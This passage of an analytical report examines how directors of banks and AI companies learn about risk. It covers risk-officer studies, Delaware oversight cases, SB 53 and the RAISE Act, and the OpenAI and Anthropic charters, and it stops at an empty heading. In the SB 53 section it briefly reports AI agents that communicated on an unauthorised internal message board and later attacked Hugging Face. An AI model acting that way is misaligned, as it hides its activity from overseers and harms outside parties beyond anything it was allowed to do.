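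The result may still be sensitive to the method. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used a shorter period and measured tail risk on the stock market's worst days, not the company's own. They estimated the effect of the same change in the index at 0.62 standard deviations of tail risk, whereas the 13.2% in the later manuscript equals roughly 0.19 standard deviations. Without adjustments for size and other features, the index and tail risk are almost uncorrelated. The adjustments are reasonable, since large banks tend to have both stronger risk management and riskier shares, but the result depends on making them well.

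Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into two parts, the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits, while better oversight was associated with fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns. Over the whole period, neither part alone had a significant relation to tail risk when they compared each company with itself. They conclude that the index captures something that neither part does alone. A sceptic could reply that a finding isn't very robust if it disappears when the index is split.

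Individual banks fit the pattern only loosely. Citigroup, which needed a large government rescue, scored 0.48 before the crisis, below the 2006 average of 0.66. But Wachovia scored 0.83 and was still close to failure when Wells Fargo bought it in 2008.

### Executives who do not owe their position to the chief executive

Outside banking, the nearest evidence concerns top executives in general. In *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013) call an executive independent if they joined the company before the current chief executive took office. Companies with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. These results held after adjusting for board independence. In a 2005 draft of the study, Landier and colleagues argued that independent-minded executives can discipline a chief executive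 even though he or she is formally their boss.

The measure is clever because it needs only two dates per executive, but we can infer little from them about anyone's motives. Good executives tend to leave a company when they can see it declining, which would lower the share of long-serving executives just as profits fell. So poor performance could produce the pattern even if independent executives didn't restrain anyone.

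The measure also works badly for companies run by their founders. Musk has led xAI from the start, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic from the start, so no executive at either company can predate the chief executive. At OpenAI, Greg Brockman counts as independent of Altman because he co-founded the company in 2015 and Altman became chief executive only in 2019, even though Brockman is one of Altman's closest allies.

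The 2011 study by Ronald Masulis and Shawn Mobbs, mentioned in the previous section, measured inside directors' independence by whether they held seats on other companies' boards. Companies with inside directors who held such seats also made better acquisitions and overstated their earnings less often. A company's share price tended to rise when one of its inside directors gained an outside seat and fall when one gave up a seat. Investors apparently valued the seats, though perhaps only as a sign of the executive's ability.

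### Careful companies choose careful arrangements

All these studies are subject to selection bias. A cautious bank may have its risk officer report directly to the board and also lend cautiously. It will then do well in a crisis whether or not the officer ever talks to the board.

An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that there are 50 cautious banks, which each lose 20% in a crisis, and 50 bold ones, which each lose 50%. Reporting lines have no effect on losses. But 30 of the cautious banks have a direct line to the board, and only 10 of the bold ones do. The average losses are then:

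- with a direct line: (30 × 20% + 10 × 50%) ÷ 40 = 27.5%
- without one: (20 × 20% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 60 = 40%

Banks with the reporting line lose 12.5 points less, but the line does not cause the difference. A regression that included a measure of caution could correct for this, but caution is largely cultural and does not appear in annual reports.

Selection can also work the other way, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a powerful risk officer. A simple comparison of banks would then understate the officer's usefulness.

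Ellul and Yerramilli tried to find out which kind of selection was at work by looking at the earlier crisis that followed Russia's debt default. The banks with the highest tail risk in that crisis, in 1998, had weaker risk management over the following decade. They also did not strengthen it more than other banks did, as would be expected if they had learned from their losses. This looks like a lasting difference in culture, which is the kind of selection that makes direct reporting lines seem more effective than they are.

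Aebi and colleagues adjusted for each bank's losses in 1998 for much the same reason, and their estimates held up (third row of the table). This is only slightly reassuring, because the 1998 losses did not significantly predict the later ones in that small sample of 75 banks and may have been a poor measure of culture there. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no statistical instrument for separating cause from selection.

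Comparing each company with itself, as Ellul and Yerramilli did, removes differences in culture that stay constant, but not the effects of changes. For example, a new and more cautious chief executive might reduce lending and promote the risk officer in the same year. To deal with this, they used the average improvement in risk management between 1998 and 2000 at other companies of similar size. They reasoned that a company tends to follow its peers, but that its peers' reforms should not directly affect its own risk years later. The second assumption is open to doubt, since companies of similar size often have similar businesses and supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result. They believe that selection and a real effect are both present and very difficult to tell apart.

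### What happened when banks had no choice

A law can solve part of the selection problem by imposing the arrangement on companies that didn't want it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger US banks to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

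*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) is the researchers' own summary of a study of banks using data from 2005 to 2018. The study compared banks that had to change to meet Dodd-Frank's risk oversight requirements with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size threshold for a risk committee with banks just below it. Of 120 estimates using several measures of risk, 3% showed a significant fall in risk, 14% showed a significant rise, and 83% showed neither. If the requirements had no effect and the study used the usual 5% standard of significance, about 2.5% of estimates would be expected to show a significant fall by chance.

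An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed. A weaker method that looked only at how risk changed at banks with new risk officers might therefore have made the officers seem responsible for the fall.

This is the best-designed study of the group, but it only examines whether a bank has a risk officer or committee, not whom the officer reports to. The evidence on officers is thinner than that on committees because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold for the second comparison. The banks that had to change had also chosen not to have these arrangements, and some of them may have been right.

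Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that banks forced to create a risk committee did not become less risky. Banks that had created one voluntarily before the law showed lower risk, especially where the committee's members knew more about risk. This result depends on the measure, because these banks had lower tail risk but more volatile share prices overall. Among large banks in the 2007–08 crisis, those with a risk committee did no better than those without.

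They also interviewed committee chairs, which few researchers in this field have done. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, often by telephone or in person between meetings, and none described a chief executive obstructing this contact. They rated how often they disagreed with management over risk policy at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That might mean that problems were settled early, or that the committees tended to go along with management, which their chairs would be unlikely to say. The chairs reported spending slightly over half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, which left less for anything else the risk officer wanted to raise.

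Other results are more favourable. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators raised their expectations, links better performance and lower tail risk to boards that formally set out how much risk they will accept. This is again an association, and the companies may differ in other ways.

The contrast between voluntary and forced adopters could be due entirely to selection, or it could arise because a risk officer's line to the board works only where directors intend to use it. If selection explains all of it, a new reporting line will change nothing at any AI company. If directors' willingness matters, a new line may help a board that wants bad news and has been unable to get it. The result on expert committees slightly favours the second explanation, though a board that recruits experts on risk was probably careful already.

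### What AI specialists have recommended

AI governance researchers have borrowed these arrangements largely by analogy. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that each developer set up an internal audit team to check its risk management and report to the board, usually through the audit committee. Schuett argued that the team could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

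He also listed three drawbacks: internal audit slows things down, senior managers can capture it, and it is only as good as the auditors' ability to recognise a practice that doesn't work. The last seems especially serious for AI, where auditors don't have decades of industry practice to compare against, as they do when they review a bank's lending controls. They can establish that staff ran the required tests before a release, but may have no way to tell whether passing those tests means that the model is safe.

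*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Schuett and six colleagues, reports a survey of specialists on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 92 people at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 (55%) replied. It listed 50 recommendations, including a chief risk officer, a risk committee on the board, and an internal audit team reporting directly to the board. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50.

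Such broad agreement is less informative than it looks, because the respondents did not have to make trade-offs, such as choosing between a risk officer and a larger budget for testing. The recommendations with the highest support, at 98%, included tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models and limits on how people can use them. The survey recorded opinions from the spring of 2023 and came out six months before OpenAI's board removed Altman, so the respondents had not yet seen a frontier AI company's board and chief executive in open conflict.

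The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of outside experts grades the practices of leading AI developers. The highest overall grade in either of its two 2025 editions was a C+. One of the six graded areas, governance and accountability, covers company structure and whistleblowing policies. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. This matters for direct board reporting because staff cannot easily use a channel if they can't compare its terms with those at other companies. But the graders work largely from published documents, so they cannot see whether an executive who used such a channel kept their job.

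### From banks to AI companies

Banks lose money on loans every week, so a risk officer who warns that a certain kind of lending is dangerous will usually be proved right or wrong within a few years, and directors can learn whether to trust them. An AI company's worst risk may be something that has never happened to it. Suppose a company has released 20 models without a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same for every release and the releases were independent, a chance as high as 14% per release would still be compatible with that record at the usual 95% level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. A head of safety who had warned the board before each release would by now have very little credibility, even though every warning could have been correct.

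In this respect the 2007–08 crisis is a better parallel than ordinary banking. Banks measured risk daily but failed to foresee a large nationwide fall in house prices, partly because their data came from years without one. The strong risk officers probably did more than read the measurements correctly. They may have had enough standing to slow down a profitable business on the basis of an argument. An AI company's safety chief needs the same standing, which is a reason to take the bank studies seriously despite their faults.

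The outcomes apply less well to AI companies, because most of these researchers measured what happened to a bank's shareholders or its loans. A risk function can protect a company's owners and still miss harm to outsiders. Wells Fargo had the highest score on Ellul and Yerramilli's index and came through the crisis well. But for years its staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and regulators fined it for this in 2016.

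AI companies also have less outside supervision than banks, and it is unclear whether this would make board oversight of risk more or less effective. Bank examiners visit regularly and read the risk committee's minutes. The committees that banks were forced to create may have made no difference because examiners were already doing the same work. If so, a direct line would matter more at an AI company, where it would duplicate less outside supervision. But examiners also keep a committee from becoming completely idle. Without them, an AI company's risk committee could hold four short meetings a year and learn nothing.

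A board could test whether a direct line to directors works without waiting for a catastrophe. It could track smaller events, such as failed safety tests, security breaches and unexpected model behavior, and record when staff first knew of each one and when a director first heard. If the line works, the time between the two should shorten, and more of the news should reach directors before the release it concerns.

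## What the law requires a board to hear

Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are incorporated, hold directors to an oversight duty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that reports serious problems to them, and must act on the warnings they receive. The courts developed this duty because directors usually have a good defence against a lawsuit over a problem they never heard about, and if ignorance always excused them, they would have a reason to stay ignorant.

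Shareholders enforce the duty through derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Most of the important rulings decide only whether a suit can go ahead. At that stage the judge assumes the shareholders' factual claims are true, so the rulings are a good guide to the law but less reliable about what happened.

### From Caremark to Blue Bell

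In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors need not look for wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. The Caremark case of 1996 changed this. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to send it patients. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He wrote in his opinion that a board must try to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can bring important information to the directors in time. But directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and he thought such a claim was among the hardest in company law to win.

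The Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006) and set out two ways directors can break their duty of oversight. They can fail completely to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million because its staff had not told the government about suspicious transactions. The court ruled for the directors. AmSouth had an officer in charge of compliance with money-laundering rules who reported to the board, and the court did not blame the directors for the transactions the system missed. A board can therefore meet its duty even if its reporting system fails to tell it about a serious problem.

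For years afterwards, almost any system seemed to be enough. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) showed that there was a limit. In 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, which makes little besides ice cream, recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholders alleged that tests had repeatedly found contamination, but that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule about when managers had to report a problem. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that its managers often discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because directors must make some effort to monitor a risk that is central to the business. Managers' compliance with regulations doesn't satisfy that duty, and neither do reports whose content is left entirely to managers.

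### What Boeing's directors heard

The Boeing case is the fullest example of such a failure. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

According to the shareholders, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and legal compliance. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. Employees could raise safety concerns with managers, but the company had no procedure for passing serious ones on to directors. Chief executive Dennis Muilenburg and his colleagues told the board about production, costs and sales, and mentioned safety only when they chose to.

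Little of this changed after the first crash. Muilenburg wrote to the directors about it a week later. In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, and Muilenburg assured the board that the aircraft was safe. The directors first discussed the crash together on 23 November, nearly four weeks after it happened, in an optional telephone call. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, had been warning his superiors about exhausted workers and production faults. He later told Congress that he wrote to Muilenburg in December and to the board in February 2019, about three weeks before the second crash.

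In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most company disputes there, allowed the suit against Boeing's directors to continue. She dismissed the claims against the company's officers, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Against the directors, she accepted both theories from Stone v. Ritter: that the board had made no real effort to set up a system for monitoring safety, and that it had then treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a warning. Boeing pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft, but, as in the Blue Bell case, managers' dealings with a regulator did not show that directors supervised the managers.

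The shareholders also had to show that the directors knew they were falling short, and most of these suits fail on that point. David Calhoun, the lead director, had told newspapers that the board met very quickly after the first crash, but the board's own records showed that it had not. Zurn inferred that directors who described good oversight to the press knew what it looked like and knew they had not provided it.

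The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes. Their insurers paid it. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with safety experience and to create an ombudsperson role for employees who do certification work on the regulator's behalf. This let some of its engineers raise concerns without going through their managers, although not directly with the board.

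*Boeing* (2021), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, places the ruling in a series of cases in which product-safety suits survived an early motion to dismiss. The boards of Blue Bell and Boeing had done almost nothing to oversee safety. An AI company with a safety committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes is in a much stronger legal position than either of them, even if the committee learns nothing important.

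### The officer's duty to report upwards

These cases left open whether the people who have the information have a duty to pass it on. In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that they do. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the company dismissed him in 2019, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court reasoned that directors get relevant and timely information only if the officers who run the company gather it and report it to them. McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties* describes the ruling as a natural extension of earlier cases.

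An officer's duty normally covers their own area, so the finance chief must watch for accounting problems and a head of safety for safety problems. The chief executive is responsible for the whole company. An especially serious warning sign may oblige an officer to speak up even if it concerns someone else's department. A chief executive who deliberately keeps such a warning from the directors may also be breaching their duty.

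Five weeks later the same judge, J. Travis Laster, dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because, according to JD Supra, the shareholders had not alleged enough to suggest that the directors responded to the harassment in bad faith. Under the two rulings, officers are expected to tell the board about such problems, and the board has wide freedom in deciding what to do next.

### Why the suits usually fail

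The main obstacle for shareholders is proving that directors acted in bad faith. A careless or badly informed director is not liable under this duty, and Delaware companies can protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Shareholders also have to support their claims with specific facts before they can use the court's powers to obtain evidence. They usually get those facts by demanding company records. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records they can normally demand, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The Boeing shareholders quoted directors' emails, which shareholders in later cases may not be able to obtain.

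This makes minutes more important. A board that expects a lawsuit has good reason to put safety on the agenda and record that it did so. That is better than Boeing's arrangement, but a board can do it with only 20 minutes a quarter and a presentation from the chief executive's staff.

A risk does not fall within the board's duty merely because it could harm outsiders. When Citigroup's shareholders argued that its directors had missed the signs of a collapse in the mortgage market, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2009. It distinguished between failing to notice illegal conduct and failing to notice that a lawful business was dangerous. Judges have been very reluctant to impose liability for the second kind of failure, though they have not ruled it out. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations, but if someone uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's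 computers, the model's maker may have broken no law. The hospital also could not bring a derivative suit unless it owned shares in the company.

AI safety laws matter to company law even when they do not mention directors. Once a statute requires a developer to follow a safety plan, ignoring the plan is illegal, and shareholders can argue that the board needed a system for checking whether managers were following it. That seems to be a straightforward application of Blue Bell, although Delaware's courts apparently have not considered it yet.

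### Direct lines in sentencing and banking rules

The oversight duty leaves boards free to choose their own reporting system. Some other American rules are more specific.

The US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when they fine a convicted company, allow a lower fine if the company has an effective compliance programme. The person who runs the programme day to day must have adequate resources and direct access to the board or one of its committees. A company normally loses the reduction if senior executives took part in the crime. Since 2010, it can keep the reduction if the head of compliance has express authority to speak personally to the board, promptly about any suspected crime and at least once a year about the programme. The programme must also have detected the crime before outsiders did, the company must have reported it promptly, and nobody running the programme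 can have been involved.

The reward can lower the range of possible fines by a third. A company with between 1,000 and 5,000 employees, as OpenAI had in July 2026, starts with a culpability score of 5 and gains 4 points if senior executives took part in the offense. A score of 9 multiplies the base fine by 1.8 to 3.6. The reward subtracts 3 points, and a score of 6 multiplies the base fine by 1.2 to 2.4. On a base fine of $10 million, the range falls from $18–36 million to $12–24 million.

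Companies rarely receive this reduction. The Sentencing Commission counted 11 reductions for compliance programmes among the 4,946 organisations sentenced in the guidelines' first 30 years. That figure understates the programmes' influence, since prosecutors also consider them when deciding whether to charge a company, and the count excludes companies that were never prosecuted. Still, this leniency encourages compliance programmes without requiring them, and because it concerns crime, it doesn't help an officer who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous to release.

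Federal Reserve rules require a bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The committee must receive the officer's reports at least quarterly, and the officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective view of risk. The rules do not specify who can dismiss the officer, but separate guidelines for the largest national banks require the board or its risk committee to approve the officer's appointment, removal and pay.

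No American rule gives the head of safety at an AI company a comparable position. In the Dodd-Frank studies discussed in the previous section, banks that had to create risk committees did not become measurably safer, so such a rule might not achieve much.

### What the AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, has the most specific AI provisions. It applies most heavily to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and have annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including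 a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These companies must give them an anonymous way to report, in good faith, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

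This gives directors a legal right to hear from people below the chief executive, which very few laws do. But the company may run the channel through staff who answer to the chief executive, which weakens that right. And if a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person but is not forbidden to, so a chief executive could read an accusation against themselves without breaking this provision.

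Quarterly updates can also leave directors uninformed for months. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, describes AI agents that began communicating on an unauthorised internal message board on 12 May 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even if an employee had reported the messages on the first day, the company could have complied with the quarterly rule without telling a director until August. The law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days but sets no deadline for telling the board.

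A separate clause bars the company from retaliating against covered employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The list does not mention directors. The board as a whole surely has authority over every employee, but a single director ordinarily has no power to give orders, so an employee who reports privately to one may have to argue about whether the clause applies.

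An employee who sues need only show that their report more likely than not contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. OpenAI would face this test if the safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 sued and could show that they had made protected reports.

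The law is weakest on enforcement. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks the transparency rules or its own framework. Those penalties do not cover the duty to share staff reports with directors, which is in a different part of the law. Not For Private Gain mentions that some critics have claimed OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, but no penalty under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026. The attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is not due until 2027.

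A company is bound by the framework it publishes, so it also has a reason to promise less. The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this in May 2026 by publishing a framework for California and EU compliance that was narrower than its existing safety policy. The coalition is not neutral, but it gives section numbers that readers can check. For example, the older policy provides for outside evaluations, while the new framework says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

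New York's RAISE Act leaves out the board almost entirely. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to describe "internal governance practices" for carrying out their safety frameworks but specifies no role for directors. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, which will give a New York regulator a firmer right to prompt news of an incident than the company's own directors have. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Polk (2026).

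The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes furthest on how a company should organise itself. Its safety chapter implements four duties in the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating models, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure. A company can satisfy the chapter's section on responsibilities by giving oversight of systemic risks to a board committee or another independent body. Under this arrangement, a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management, and must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the overseers that the process works.

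This resembles the arrangement at large banks, except that the Code does not require the risk officer to report to the board or restrict who can dismiss them. Its language on retaliation is even weaker. It lists not punishing people who take concerns to the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside staff surveys and reporting channels that people actually use.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties have applied since August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. The Commission had not used them to fine any frontier developer by early December. Since August, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects managers and non-executive directors as well as ordinary staff, but someone employed in San Francisco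 would find it difficult to use.

| Rule | What directors must hear | Protection for the person who reports | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware oversight duty | Serious problems, through a system the board chooses | None | In force; shareholders' suits rarely succeed |
| Federal Reserve rule | Risk officer's reports, at least quarterly | Pay must support objectivity | In force for large banks only |
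| SB 53 | Safety staff's reports and the company's responses, at least quarterly | Yes, for covered employees | In force; no known penalty |
| RAISE Act | Nothing specified | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code | Assurance about how the company manages systemic risks | An example of good culture | Voluntary |

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, including inside the company, even if nobody has broken a law. Existing federal law mostly protects people who report fraud on investors. That protection covers reporting a false statement about safety in a share prospectus, but not reporting the danger itself.

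### An executive whom the chief executive has shut out

Suppose a chief executive leaves the finance chief out of important meetings, as Altman reportedly did with Sarah Friar. California's general whistleblower statute protects her if she reports a suspected breach of the law to someone with authority over her, but none of these rules protects her if she merely thinks the company is spending too much. SB 53 covers finance chiefs only if they are also responsible for safety incidents. Being left out of meetings is also hard to challenge by itself, because a retaliation claim requires an earlier protected report and a court might not consider a few missed meetings serious enough.

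Under the McDonald's ruling, she has a duty to tell the board about serious problems in her area, so she can present a call to the chair of the audit committee as an obligation rather than disloyalty. A chief executive who told her not to call would be in an awkward legal position. But the ruling doesn't prevent the chief executive from dismissing her afterwards, and the board would normally decide whether the company sues over what happened.

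A head of safety is better off, at least in California. SB 53 probably covers them, and they can report anonymously and go to the attorney general if the company does nothing. But anonymity does little to protect someone whose knowledge or writing style identifies them, and there may be only three or four people who could have written the report. They also need evidence of a specific danger. If the chief executive stops inviting them to release meetings, they lose the information they would need to show one, and SB 53 doesn't entitle them to it.

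Delaware law entitles each director to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role, without the chief executive's consent. Few directors use this right, partly because they do not know which records to request. An excluded executive who has not seen the latest test results or budget papers can often still tell a director which ones to ask for.

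## What the AI companies' own charters provide

Delaware law lets directors choose how they learn about trouble, so much depends on each company's own rules. The main document is the charter, or certificate of incorporation, which a company files with the state. It determines whose shares elect the directors. Internal policies and agreements with regulators add further rules. An executive at odds with the chief executive would want to know who elects the directors, who can remove the chief executive, which body reviews safety, and which executives may go to the board on their own.

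The board can dismiss the chief executive at every company that has its own board. The companies differ mainly in who can replace directors who dismiss the chief executive or refuse to do so.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. OpenAI accepted the terms in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar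 terms.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. As long as it holds them, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, in most cases, create new shares that vote on directors. Neither document mentions dismissing the chief executive. That is the company board's job, but the Foundation could replace directors who refused.

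In practice the two boards are nearly the same people. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Altman therefore sits on the board that appoints the directors who supervise him. If those directors trusted him too much, the people with the power to replace them would be the same directors plus Kolter. One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors see the company's board papers.

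The 2025 terms slightly reduce the overlap between the two boards. They call for a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. As of September, OpenAI had not designated one. It had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Two Foundation-only directors would still be a small minority, though two dissenters would be harder to ignore than one. Directors on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

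On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called this the most important improvement on the original plan, but maintained that the restructuring as a whole contradicted the charity's purpose.

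The rule's value depends on what counts as a safety question. Delaying a launch because a model failed a test surely counts. Moving computing power from testing to a new product may look like a budget decision to the finance chief and a safety decision to the head of testing. OpenAI has not published how it decides which questions are safety questions, according to Not For Private Gain.

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation. Under the memorandum, a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power is unusually strong for a committee of outside directors, and the committee has used it to ask for delays.

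The committee's rights to information are weaker. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and any other safety information they are given. But if managers don't tell the directors about a failed test, these rights don't entitle him to hear about it either.

The terms let the Foundation ask for access to the company's employees when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. The committee could presumably use this to question a researcher without Altman's consent, but it would have to know whom to ask. Neither document gives an executive the right to approach the committee uninvited.

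The committee also needs time and expertise. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The members probably have to rely on summaries written by people who work for the chief executive.

OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general provides some outside pressure. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. An employee who saw managers bypass the committee could tell the office, but probably couldn't sue to enforce the memorandum, because only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to it.

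### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no parent nonprofit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This basic duty includes no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule, so an Anthropic director may weigh profit against safety when deciding whether to release a model.

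A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is supposed to keep the balance honest. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes an arrangement that works in four steps:

1. Up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, run the trust. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.
2. The trust holds a single Class T share, with which it elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.
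3. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
4. The board selects and oversees the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

This structure was due to take effect when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a sale that raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Public shareholders cannot hold more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

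A trust that elects most of a company's directors can, in principle, have the chief executive dismissed. Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, and the company's filing denies it any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. The charter in force at the time seems to have worked less directly. It required the company to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave the trust a chance to act through the directors it elects.

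That reading comes from loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer who went through the charter. The post also shows that the trust can be entitled to choose a majority of directors without having one on the board. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but Jay Kreps resigned from one in May 2026 and had not been replaced by 7 October. That left Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, apparently all chosen by the trust, alongside chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three on an ordinary matter, and the chief executive could break a tie. The tie-break does not apply when he has a conflict of interest, as he would over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would still have left him in his job.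 The trust could have fixed this at any time by filling the seat.

#### How shareholders can change the trust

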